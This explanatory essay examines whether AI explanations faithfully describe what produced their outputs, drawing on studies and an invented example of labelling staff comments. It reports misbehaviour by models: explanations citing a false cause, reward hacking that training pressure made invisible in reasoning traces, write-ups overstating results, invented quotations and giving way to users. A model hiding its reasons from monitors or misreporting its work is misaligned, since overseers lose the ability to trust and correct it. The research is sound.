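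None of these four studies measured whether people trusted the system more when it was right than when it was wrong, or whether they caught its errors. High usability ratings don't show either, since people can enjoy using a system and still overlook its mistakes. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups the same labelled comments, with some labels deliberately wrong. One group would ask about the labels in attached threads and the other in an ordinary chat, and the researchers would count the wrong labels each group caught and the right ones it rejected.

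### What a copied conversation leaves out

Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari define exactly what a branch copies. The state of a conversation is an ordered list of messages,

S = ⟨m₁, m₂, …, mₙ⟩

where each message consists of its text, the role of whoever produced it (user, assistant or system) and optional details such as the time and the name of the model. A branch is then

S_B = S_C ⊕ Δ_B

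where S_C is the copied list, Δ_B is the list of messages added in the branch, and ⊕ joins the two end to end.

This definition doesn't describe how the model arrived at a message. If the manager's list had included "dissatisfied with scheduling", the model might have given that theme almost as high a probability as the label it chose for comment 212. The branch would contain the chosen label but not the probabilities. A model answering in the thread therefore has much the same written evidence about the label as a colleague reading the transcript. Claude Code does reuse some stored computation for /btw, called a prompt cache. This saves the model from processing the same conversation twice and keeps the cost of the question low, but the cache isn't a readable record of the model's reasons.

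Anthropic suggests using /btw to ask about code that Claude has already read or decisions it made earlier. The conversation is a better record of Claude's actions than of its judgements. An answer about a file Claude opened can rest on the file's contents, which are in the conversation, but when Claude chose one approach over another, the conversation may contain only the choice and whatever Claude wrote about it at the time.

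When a conversation grows long, Claude Code can free up space by summarising it. If that happened after the labelling, the exact wording of comment 212 might no longer be in the context, and Claude could not reopen the spreadsheet to find it when answering a side question.

### Corrections that stay in the thread

Suppose the manager objects to comment 212's label in a branch, and the model agrees that the comment is a complaint. The main conversation still contains the old label, so a summary written there will count the comment as satisfied. The manager might reasonably think the label had been corrected, since the model just agreed. The old label remains because branches are isolated by design. Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari prove that nothing a user does in one branch of their system alters another, because each branch has its own copy of the messages.

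Their system has an "inject" command for conclusions that are needed in another branch. It copies chosen messages into that branch, directly after the history the two branches share and before anything the receiving branch has added since. Suppose the main conversation had produced a summary counting 61 satisfied employees while the manager was in the side thread. After the injection, the correction would appear above that summary, although the model wrote the summary without it. A person or model reading from top to bottom could then treat the 61 as already corrected. The system stores the source and time of each injection, so an interface could display the true order.

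Injecting a message also changes only the conversation. A spreadsheet, chart or headcount made earlier keeps the old label until someone reruns the step that produced it. The same is true when the result comes back automatically, as with Claude Code's /subtask.

Automatic return is also risky because a model sometimes agrees with a user who is wrong, and the thread would then put an error into a sound analysis. One way to handle both problems is to end the thread with a specific proposal, such as moving comment 212 to a new theme called "dissatisfied with scheduling". The manager would see which counts and summaries would change before accepting or rejecting it, and the software would save the thread with the new label.

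## Whether the model's explanation describes what produced the output

A colleague who opened the saved thread on comment 212 would probably take the model's explanation of its label as an account of how the model chose that label. The colleague could not tell from the text alone whether that is correct.

### A sensible explanation of the wrong cause

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader and faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output. Readers can judge plausibility for themselves, but they need evidence about the model to judge faithfulness.

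Suppose the manager's list has twenty themes, with "satisfied with scheduling" first and "dissatisfied with scheduling" ninth, and the model tends to pick whichever of two related themes comes earlier. It labels comment 212, which calls the rota "fine", as "satisfied with scheduling", and would have done the same if the writer had said "tolerable". When the manager asks why, the model replies that the writer describes the rota as fine, which indicates acceptance. A hurried person might draw the same conclusion from that word, but the model chose the label because of the list's order, so its explanation of the cause is false. Many readers would still prefer it to the faithful reply, "that theme came first", which would sound absurd.

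An explanation can also be faithful when the label is wrong. If the model had relied on "fine" and ignored the clause about children, its explanation would be accurate even though the employee was unhappy. This would be useful for the manager to know, because the model would probably have mislabeled other complaints that open with a polite word.

Models can justify decisions they did not make. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gave the model a decision in each prompt and asked only for a justification. The model had no decision process of its own to describe, but it still produced justifications, and their quality varied with the demographic group of the person the decision was about.

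Nobody can read the true cause of an output directly from a large network, so researchers have to test explanations indirectly. They can plant a cause and see whether the explanation mentions it, change whatever the explanation cites and see whether the output changes, or check whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers.

### Planting a hint

To run a hint test on the staff comments, researchers might add a sentence to the manager's instructions: "The regional director believes most staff like the new rota." They would have the model label the comments once without the sentence and once with it, then pick out the comments whose label changed from "dissatisfied" to "satisfied". Some labels change between runs anyway, so they would also repeat the run without the sentence to see how often that happens. If many more labels change when the sentence is present, it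 must have caused most of the changes. The researchers would then count how many of the explanations for those labels mention the director. An explanation that cites only the word "fine" has probably left out something that affected the label.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues did influential early work of this kind in 2023. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, they used questions designed to expose social stereotypes. The models' step-by-step reasoning often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the stereotype that had influenced it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Chen, Benton and colleagues in 2025, used hidden cues again on models trained to write out their reasoning, and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

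Hint tests work only if models take the hint, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that this is becoming uncommon. They quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". If a model ignores the director's opinion, its explanation has no influence to omit, so the result doesn't indicate how the model would explain a label that depended on something nobody planted, such as the order of the themes.

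### How training can remove the mention

Developers can also make a reasoning trace less faithful by accident. During training, software scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to earn high scores through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning.

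Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, states that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

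This run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply to other systems. The result is still worrying, because anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Something similar could happen with the staff comments. Suppose the list has no theme for complaints about the rota, and the model's trace for comment 212 includes the sentence "nothing here fits a complaint, so I will use the closest theme". A developer might mark such sentences down because they look like careless work. The model could then learn to leave them out while still putting complaints under the closest theme, and the manager would lose the clearest sign that the list is missing a theme.

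### Changing what the explanation cites

The manager can run a simpler test without access to the model's training. The explanation cites the word "fine", so the manager can replace that word, resubmit the comment and see whether the label changes. If "fine" was the cause, a less favourable word should make the label "satisfied with scheduling" less likely.

One rerun is not enough, because the same model can label the same comment differently each time. The table shows invented results for 50 runs of each version, each in a new conversation. The list of themes again has "satisfied" first and "dissatisfied" ninth, and the model chose only these two.

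| Version | Labelled "satisfied" | Labelled "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| Original comment and list | 41 | 9 |
| Comma after "fine" removed | 40 | 10 |
| "Fine" replaced with "tolerable" | 38 | 12 |
| Original comment, with the two themes swapped in the list | 14 | 36 |

Replacing "fine" lowered the share of "satisfied" labels from 82% to 76%. Removing a comma, which should not matter, lowered it to 80%, so most of the small drop could be chance. Swapping the order of the themes in the list lowered the share to 28%. The explanation cited "fine", which had little effect, and omitted the list order, which had a large effect.

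How much confidence these counts deserve depends on the number of runs. If the two versions produce the label in shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of *n* runs each, the standard error of the difference is

√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

The standard error of the difference between "fine" and "tolerable" is about 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the observed 6-point drop therefore runs from a rise of about 10 points to a drop of about 22. Fifty runs cannot rule out that "fine" had a moderate effect, and narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 500 runs of each version. Swapping the themes had a clear effect, with an interval of about 38 to 70 points.

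A manager who tried each wording only once could easily reach the wrong conclusion. If the shares in the table are the true probabilities, there is about a one in five chance (0.82 × 0.24) of getting "satisfied" with "fine" and then "dissatisfied" with "tolerable". The explanation would then appear to pass the test, although the word hardly affected the output.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that this variation makes existing faithfulness tests unsuitable for language models' explanations of themselves. It notes that deleting a comma can change an output, and that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse. Both are good reasons to include a harmless edit for comparison and to keep the rest of the prompt identical. But the test still seems worth keeping, because repeated runs can measure the variation. The explanation may also vary, and if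 the manager asks "why?" five times and gets three different causes, there is no single explanation to test.

Some researchers have the model propose the edit itself. In 2025, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that such edits were much larger than necessary. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Larger models were better at writing edits that changed their own answers, with a gain of 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, and the edits stayed close in meaning to the original text. But an edit can change the label without identifying what caused the original one. If the model rewrote comment 212 to read "The new rota is awful, I suppose, if you never see your children", the label would probably change to "dissatisfied" even if the order of the themes had determined the original label.

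*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tests an explanation by editing it while keeping the question the same. The model first answers with its own explanation supplied as supporting text. It then rewrites the explanation, changing as little as possible, so that it supports a different answer. In a new session, the model answers the original question with the rewritten explanation supplied. If the answer switches as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. This is a weak test of what the manager wants to know, because the model had no explanation to read when it labelled comment 212. The test shows that an explanation's content influences the model when the model reads it, and a false explanation could influence it just as much.

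### Predicting the model's other answers

If an explanation correctly describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do with a similar input. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. To test it on comment 212, they would show an observer the comment, its label and a new comment, such as "The new rota is fine, I suppose, if you live next door." The observer predicts the model's label for the new comment, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers then run the model on the new comment to check both predictions, and repeat this with many comments.

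Mayne and colleagues turn the results into a score called normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the observers' accuracy without explanations and A₁ is their accuracy with them. The denominator is the largest improvement possible. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 0.30, or 30%. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

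They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a person in a sentence or two and asked for one of two answers, for example whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to quit. In these pairs, the second question came from another record in the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two details. This avoided the nonsensical cases that artificial edits can create. Five language models acted as the observers.

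Every model's explanations improved the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%). The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. The results were similar when observers read the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

Part of the remaining gap comes from randomness, because even a perfect explanation can't let an observer always predict a model that gives different answers to the same input. The original version of comment 212 received "satisfied" in 41 of 50 runs, so an observer who always predicted that label would still be wrong 18% of the time. To measure this limit, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly. Qwen3-32B could have reached an NSG of at most 78%, and it scored 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from something other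 than randomness.

Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

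The wider pattern does not suggest that the explanations conceal bias, although that example does. In predictions of income, explanations were most likely to mislead when a person's education or occupation changed, while changes to sex, race or age made no difference to how often they misled. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the details most relevant to the task.

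NSG also depended heavily on the subject, averaging 43% for predicting diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. The staff comments differ from both because they are free text and the model chooses among twenty themes. The manager could test how well explanations work there by hiding the model's labels on twenty comments, predicting those labels from its explanations of similar comments, and comparing the predictions with the labels.

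### Whether a model can know why it answered

Sarkar argues that language models cannot explain themselves because the explanation comes from a second run of the model. This argument would apply even to an explanation that turned out to be right. A real account of the first run would have to draw on facts about it, such as the training data, weights or internal activity involved. If the second run has no access to those facts, Sarkar argues, its explanation cannot reflect them. In Sarkar's view, asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism that produced the answer.

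*From Plausible to Actionable*, published in July 2026, agrees with Sarkar that models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. There is some reason to doubt this, because when the manager types "why?" in the same conversation, the same network processes the same instructions and comment again to produce a reply. It therefore repeats much of the computation that led to the label, and some of that computation could in principle shape the explanation.

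Mayne and colleagues tested whether models explain their own answers better than other models can. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer. If explanations are only sensible commentary on the question, the replacement should work equally well. It worked slightly less well for all five families. For GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The difference was smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0% and 33.2%. The Gemma models write no separate reasoning trace, so their advantage could not have come from reading one. The researchers interpret the advantage of models' own explanations as evidence of introspection.

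Most of the benefit of self-explanations for prediction did not depend on self-knowledge, though. In every family, explanations from an outside model that had seen only the question and the answer produced about nine-tenths of that benefit.

The remaining advantage could also have a more mundane cause. A network that gives a lot of weight to a patient's age when it makes a diagnosis may also tend to mention age whenever it discusses that patient. Its explanation would then match its decision because the same network produced both, without the second run examining the first. Mayne and colleagues also varied at random whether the model wrote its answer or its explanation first, and an explanation that comes first can influence the answer. The manager always asks "why?" after the answer, when the explanation can no longer influence it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's conclusion that the evidence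 does not yet show models monitoring their own states still seems right.

Sarkar's claim about the mechanism therefore still stands, at least for now. But Sarkar also concluded that these explanations are valuable for promoting critical thinking "rather than for understanding the model", and the prediction results contradict that. An observer who reads a model's explanations usually understands its behaviour a little better, whether or not the explanations come from introspection.

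Sarkar proposes that a model asked to explain itself should say that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its output. The arguments would help a manager who wants to know whether the label on comment 212 is right, but the disclaimer would lead the manager to discard useful information about how the model treats other comments. The model would be more accurate if it called its explanation a guess about what caused the label, and it should offer to rerun the comment without the word the explanation cites.

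### Whether readers can tell the difference

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using AI assistants to choose headlines. The assistants' suggestions came with explanations in several styles, some of which the researchers had told the model to write as false accounts of its reasoning. Participants rated each response separately, then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness.

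When people rated responses separately, their trust averaged close to four out of five and did not differ significantly between styles. They trusted an assistant that had lied about its reasons roughly as much as one that had not. When they compared responses side by side, they ranked the false explanations lower.

Participants may have marked the false explanations down for being less plausible, rather than because comparison helped them detect unfaithfulness. In their comments, they said that irrelevant information and metaphors made a response less trustworthy. They could not have known what had actually caused each headline. The researchers did not know either, and assumed that the ordinary explanations were accurate. A false explanation as sensible as "the writer describes the rota as fine" might have ranked well. In a side thread, the manager normally sees only one explanation at a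 time anyway.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) put 28 volunteers in the role of the observer. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question. The researchers told them to predict the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong. Language models wrote some of the related questions, and the researchers made others by fixed methods, such as changing "all" to "some" or adding a relevant fact.

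With explanations, the accuracy of the volunteers' predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Explanations came only in the second phase of the study, so practice may account for part of either change. The sample was also too small to measure a two-point gain in accuracy reliably.

Language models gained much more from explanations in the same research. Averaged over three models' explanations, a weaker AI judge improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15. Explanations written after the answer helped the judges as much as step-by-step reasoning did. The judges could decline to guess when they had too little to go on, so some of their gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, an AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. It is therefore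 risky to assume that a manager would benefit as much as the language models that Mayne and colleagues used as observers.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest that explanations help when they give a criterion that can be applied to a new question. One volunteer had to predict whether the model would answer that few American students are guaranteed lunch at school. The explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and the volunteer used eligibility to make the prediction. Explanations helped less when the new question changed a condition they had not covered. For comment 212, the explanation "the writer describes the rota as fine" would give the manager little idea of how the model would label "The new rota is a nightmare, but my manager has been kind about it".

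Sometimes an explanation led a volunteer to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive without being diagnostic. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

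## Checking an interpretation against its source

Even if the manager cannot tell whether the model's explanation is faithful, they can still check the label against comment 212, because the label's provenance shows which comment it came from. With only an explanation, they could judge how convincing its reasons are, such as "the writer accepts the new rota", but would not know where to check them.

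Suppose the model has also summarised all 400 comments and concluded that staff are content with the new rota. The table lists four possible problems with the evidence for that conclusion.

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | The summary quotes "the new rota suits everyone", which nobody wrote | Search the comments for those words |
| Real quotation that does not support the claim | The summary quotes "The new rota is fine" from comment 212 | Read the whole comment |
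| Evidence left out | The summary quotes three happy employees and ignores 40 complaints | List what the comments say that the summary does not mention |
| Wrong input | The software sent the model only the first 300 comments | Look at a stored record of what the model received |

A quotation link catches the first of these errors and makes the second easier to spot. A claim-to-evidence table can reveal the second and third. The fourth may be impossible to find unless the software kept a record at the time.

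### Links to the quoted words

A quotation link takes the reader from quoted words to their place in the source. Software can test the link by searching the source for those words, without understanding the text. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added such a test to an assistant for writing stories about climate change. A green underline meant that the software had found the quotation word for word or nearly so, yellow meant a partial match, and red meant little more than isolated keywords. Clicking a quotation opened the source document at that passage.

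A simple text search flagged 84 of the model's 1,340 quotations in the study with a yellow or red underline. The researchers checked those 84 by hand and found 79 errors and five false alarms. Of the 79 incorrect quotations, the model had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six.

Invented quotations were more common in *Story Ribbons*, a tool by Yeh, Menon and colleagues (2025) that charts the plots of literary works. Before correction, 97% of the quotations its language model gave from plays were real, compared with 85% of those from novels, poems and non-fiction. When the software couldn't find a quotation in the source, it substituted the model's short explanation of what the character was feeling. This removed the false quotation, but a blank space would have been more informative than an explanation where there should have been evidence.

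If 15% of a model's quotations do not exist, at most 85% can be good evidence for its claims. The true share will be lower, because some real quotations mislead. For example, "The new rota is fine" would get a green underline. A text search also cannot detect the problems raised by two of Xu and colleagues' participants, one of whom called the assistant's answers about hydrogen misleading, while the other noticed outdated sources.

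To measure support directly, someone has to read each cited passage and judge whether it supports the statement it is attached to. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes two scores that researchers use for this. Precision is the share of citations that support their statements, and recall is the share of statements that are supported by their citations. If a summary makes ten statements with twelve citations, and nine of those citations support their statements, precision is 75%. If those nine citations cover only six of the ten statements, recall is 60%. A model could raise its precision by citing only its safest statements, so a reader needs both scores.

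### Citations that nobody opens

Citations can affect readers who never follow them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own in March 2024 and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five numbered links. The links led some participants to web pages relevant to the answer and the rest to pages chosen at random from those found for other people's questions.

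Compared with no citations, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones raised it by 0.13. Five citations did not raise trust more than one did.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the evidence is weak. The remaining 0.13 points is not much larger than the standard error of either estimate, which is about 0.09. They also treated every rating as independent, although each person gave ten, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

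The study's clearer finding is that people seldom checked the citations. They did so for 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%, and "checking" only meant holding the mouse over a number to see the web address. When people checked random citations, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be chance. Finding an irrelevant citation also had no clear effect on people's trust in the next few answers.

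In this experiment, the software took GPT-4's finished answer, searched Google for it and attached the top results as citations. Even the relevant citations were therefore like post-hoc explanations, because a page found this way may support the answer but the answer did not come from it. A reader cannot tell from a number in brackets whether a page was the source of an answer or was found afterwards. Either kind of citation can help someone who reads it, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers.

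### Matching claims with evidence

A quotation link leads only to evidence that a summary used, so it cannot show what the summary left out. PaperTrail addresses this by comparing the claims in the source documents with the claims in the model's answer. A language model first lists the claims in each document, and the software finds sentences that support them. When the user asks a question, the system splits the answer into claims, selects the document claims relevant to the question and matches the two sets. Document claims that appear in the answer are shown in teal, and those missing from it are shown in red. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers.

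For the summary of staff comments, the red list might include "the new rota keeps parents from seeing their children". The manager could then ask why the summary does not mention this.

But a language model also produces the table, and it makes mistakes. In a test on 50 biomedical abstracts, PaperTrail's method recovered 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked. On a second set, where another language model had written the reference claims, it recovered 62%. If the system misses a complaint when listing the claims, that complaint will never appear in red. PaperTrail also measures how similar the text of the evidence in an answer is to the evidence from the documents, and uses this to decide whether the answer's evidence may be unsupported. Sentences with opposite meanings can have similar wording, such as "most staff like the rota" and "most staff dislike the rota".

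Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words. One was a summary comparing four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of the papers against critics. Participants used PaperTrail for one text and ordinary links to source passages for the other.

Their trust in the model was lower with PaperTrail, at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. They did not edit the text any more heavily, though. The researchers measured reliance as

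R = 1 − *d*/*m*

where *d* is the number of words a person would have to add, delete or replace to turn the AI's draft into the participant's final version, and *m* is the length of the longer version. The count ignores common words such as "the". A participant who changed nothing would score 1. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, and the difference was not significant. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, and the researchers suggest that learning it may have taken effort away from editing.

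PaperTrail may still have helped people correct errors, because the score doesn't distinguish corrections from other edits. Someone who changed only "satisfied" to "dissatisfied" in a draft of 150 counted words would score 0.99, and so would someone who replaced one harmless adjective. To find out whether it helped, the researchers would have had to count how many of the draft's errors each person fixed.

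In Xu and colleagues' study, by contrast, trust was higher with the coloured underlines. The 26 participants, all creative professionals, gave an average trust rating of 5.11 out of 7 with the underlines and 4.58 without them. One likely reason is that about 94% of the quotations were green, whereas PaperTrail shows omissions in red and almost any short answer omits something. The colours may have reassured or worried people regardless of how good each answer was.

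It is unclear whether the underlines made people check more. Participants held the mouse over citations six times as often with the underlines, but 525 of those 555 hovers were on the coloured underlines, which the ordinary version did not have. They opened an average of 2.6 source documents with the underlines and 1.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

A table can also show evidence against a claim. *Criticality*, a decision-making tool by Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026), labels each passage it finds as supporting, neutral or contradictory and explains the connection. If the manager's tool did this for comment 212, it could mark "The new rota is fine" as supporting the label and the clause about children as contradicting it. Thirteen people wrote justifications for decisions using Criticality and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and raters who did not know which system was used preferred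 those written with Criticality. The tool also let people edit the model's assumptions and reasoning, so the evidence labels may have contributed little to the improvement.

### Keeping the prompt, the input and the output

Links and tables help readers check the evidence they can see, but they cannot show that the software cut off half of a comment or used an old list of themes. To find those errors, someone needs the prompt, input and output from the original analysis.

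QualAnalyzer, a free add-on for Google Sheets and Docs, keeps all three for every item. Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, built it for researchers who analyse interviews and other texts. They define process auditability as how far someone can trace a conclusion back to the data, the instructions, the output for each item and the way those outputs were combined. Their tool sends each item to the model separately. In simplified form, each output is

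*y* = M(τ(*s*, *x*))

where *s* is the item, *x* is any added context, τ is the template that combines them into a prompt, M is the model with its settings, and *y* is the output. Each *s* has its own *y* in the same row of the spreadsheet. The manager could open row 212 and see exactly which comment and which themes the model had received. If the list had no theme for complaints about the rota, or a spreadsheet error had paired the comment with the wrong label, the row would show it.

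Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model working one item at a time misses patterns across items. A model given only comment 212 cannot detect that nine other employees made the same sarcastic remark, so someone has to look for such patterns afterwards.

In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, GPT-5.2 read 23 interview transcripts and counted mentions of ethics review boards, the committees that approve research on people. It found 43 mentions in one run and 44 in another. The published human analysis had found 33, although it covered more transcripts. The two runs agreed perfectly on which transcripts mentioned the boards, but a model can be consistent and still overcount. Lu and colleagues do not settle which count was right, but the tool saved the quoted passages behind each of its counts, so other researchers can read the extra mentions and decide.

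In their other case study, Lu and colleagues saved a written justification with each score the model gave a school essay. They describe these justifications as the reasoning that produced the scores, but the record proves only that the model wrote them.

Records become more important when a model reports on work that nobody watched. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent leading models achieved no more than 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments using thousands of dollars of computing. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

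The percentage compares two gains over the same starting point:

(model's method − starting score) / (human method − starting score)

Suppose ordinary training scores 40, the human method 60 and the model's method 43 (these numbers are invented). The model's method has closed 3 points of the 20-point gap, or 15%. Its write-up might quote the score correctly but describe it as a major advance. A reader who followed a link from the write-up to the score would find the correct number and no sign that the description was exaggerated.

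To judge the claim, a reader would need the score for ordinary training under the same conditions and a log of every experiment, including the failures. If the model tried 30 variations and reported only the best, 43 might be luck, and the reader could find the other 29 only in the complete log. The reader would also need to know which measure of success the model had chosen before it saw any results, since it could otherwise pick whichever looked best. They would also need results on test questions the model had not used to adjust its method. The software has to save all of this automatically, because a log the model writes afterwards could contain the same exaggeration.

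### When two careful readers disagree

A complete record can prove that the model read comment 212 in full, but it cannot settle what a comment means. In another invented example, comment 87 reads, "I've got used to the new rota." One careful reader might label it "satisfied with scheduling" and another "resigned to it" without either of them misreading the comment.

Experts often disagree about how to label interview answers. *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) used interviews with software engineers about their well-being. One engineer, asked how the company promotes diversity, answered, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." One coder labelled this "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion", which names only the subject, while another chose "Not perceiving DEI initiatives", which reports what the engineer said about it.

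Four experts compared the labels that human researchers and a language model had given to 24 passages, without knowing which were which. They chose the model's labels 61% of the time, but all four agreed on only five passages. One expert preferred the model's labels in 20 of 23 choices and another in 10 of 24. Martinez Montes and colleagues suggest that the experts may have preferred the model's labels partly because they were more polished.

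An explanation can help in such cases by stating the definition behind a label. If the model defines "satisfied" to include anyone who accepts the rota, the manager can see why comment 87 received that label and can object to the definition. Yeh and colleagues had this problem when their model divided novels into scenes differently each time. A literary scholar on the team pointed out that there may be no single correct division. The team decided that a new scene starts when the location changes, gave the model that definition and asked it to justify each break. The definition did not make the divisions correct, but they became more consistent and readers could see what the tool counted as a scene.

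*DeTAILS*, by Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025), lets researchers edit the definitions the model uses. The model proposes a codebook, a list of labels with their meanings, and the researcher revises it before the model labels the rest of the data. If the researcher later changes a definition, the software updates the labels and themes that depend on it. If the manager narrowed "satisfied" to exclude grudging acceptance, the software would recheck comment 87 and every comment like it.

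Eighteen qualitative researchers used DeTAILS to analyse Reddit posts. Their final versions stayed close to the model's suggestions, which could mean the suggestions were good or that people tend to keep what they are given. The second possibility is a concern because novices sometimes trusted fluent output too much. Participants also often put their effort into checking the model's work instead of questioning their own assumptions.

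Comparing several explanations can also reveal inconsistency. Suppose the model labels comment 87 "satisfied" because the writer has adapted to the rota, but labels comment 301, "You get used to it", "resigned" because the writer has merely adapted. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, but the manager can see from reading both that the model is not applying one definition, without having to decide which label is better. If the outputs are saved, the manager can easily compare explanations by sorting the spreadsheet by label.

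A system can also offer a rival reading. *Efficiency with Rigor!* (Gao, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes MindCoder, which shows the model's reasons for its labels and its criticism of its own work, and gives the user space to write notes. MindCoder also logs what the user does at each step and includes that history in the finished codebook. A later reader could therefore see whether the manager had considered "resigned" for comment 87 before settling on "satisfied", which QualAnalyzer's record of prompts and outputs would not show.

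Gao and colleagues had 12 people analyse data with MindCoder and with Atlas.ti, a commercial program that also uses a language model. Two outside experts judged the MindCoder results more trustworthy. Their judgment is encouraging for readers who want to follow an analysis, but a well-documented analysis can look trustworthy and still be wrong.

The experts in Martinez Montes and colleagues' study noticed a similar risk when they rated another set of the model's labels on eight criteria. The model's explanations of why it had chosen each passage scored highest, averaging 3.21 out of 4, and its balance between surface and deeper meanings scored lowest, at 2.59. The experts warned that "strong justifications sometimes masked weak codes [labels]". This was their impression, and the study did not test it by having people rate the same labels with and without explanations.

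The manager can reduce the risk by reading comment 87 and choosing a label before opening the model's explanation. They can then ask the model for the best case for the other label. If the cases for "satisfied" and "resigned" are equally strong, the manager should stop comparing arguments and decide what the category is for. To find out who might leave over the rota, the manager should probably count "resigned" comments separately. That may be unnecessary if they only need to know whether people can work the new shifts.

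## What happens when the user challenges the answer

The manager can also tell the model that a label looks wrong and see whether it changes its answer, but the reply can mislead in two opposite ways.

Suppose the model has correctly labelled comment 212 "dissatisfied with scheduling". The manager, who has read only the first few words of the comment, types "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model apologises, replies that the writer calls the new rota fine, and wrongly changes the label to "satisfied with scheduling", even though the manager gave it no reason to.

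Now suppose the label was "satisfied with scheduling" all along, and the manager objects that the writer never sees their children. The model replies that "fine" is the comment's only assessment of the rota, that "I suppose" is ordinary reserve, and that people often joke about family life once they have adjusted to a change. Each point sounds reasonable, so the manager accepts the label.

### How researchers test for giving way

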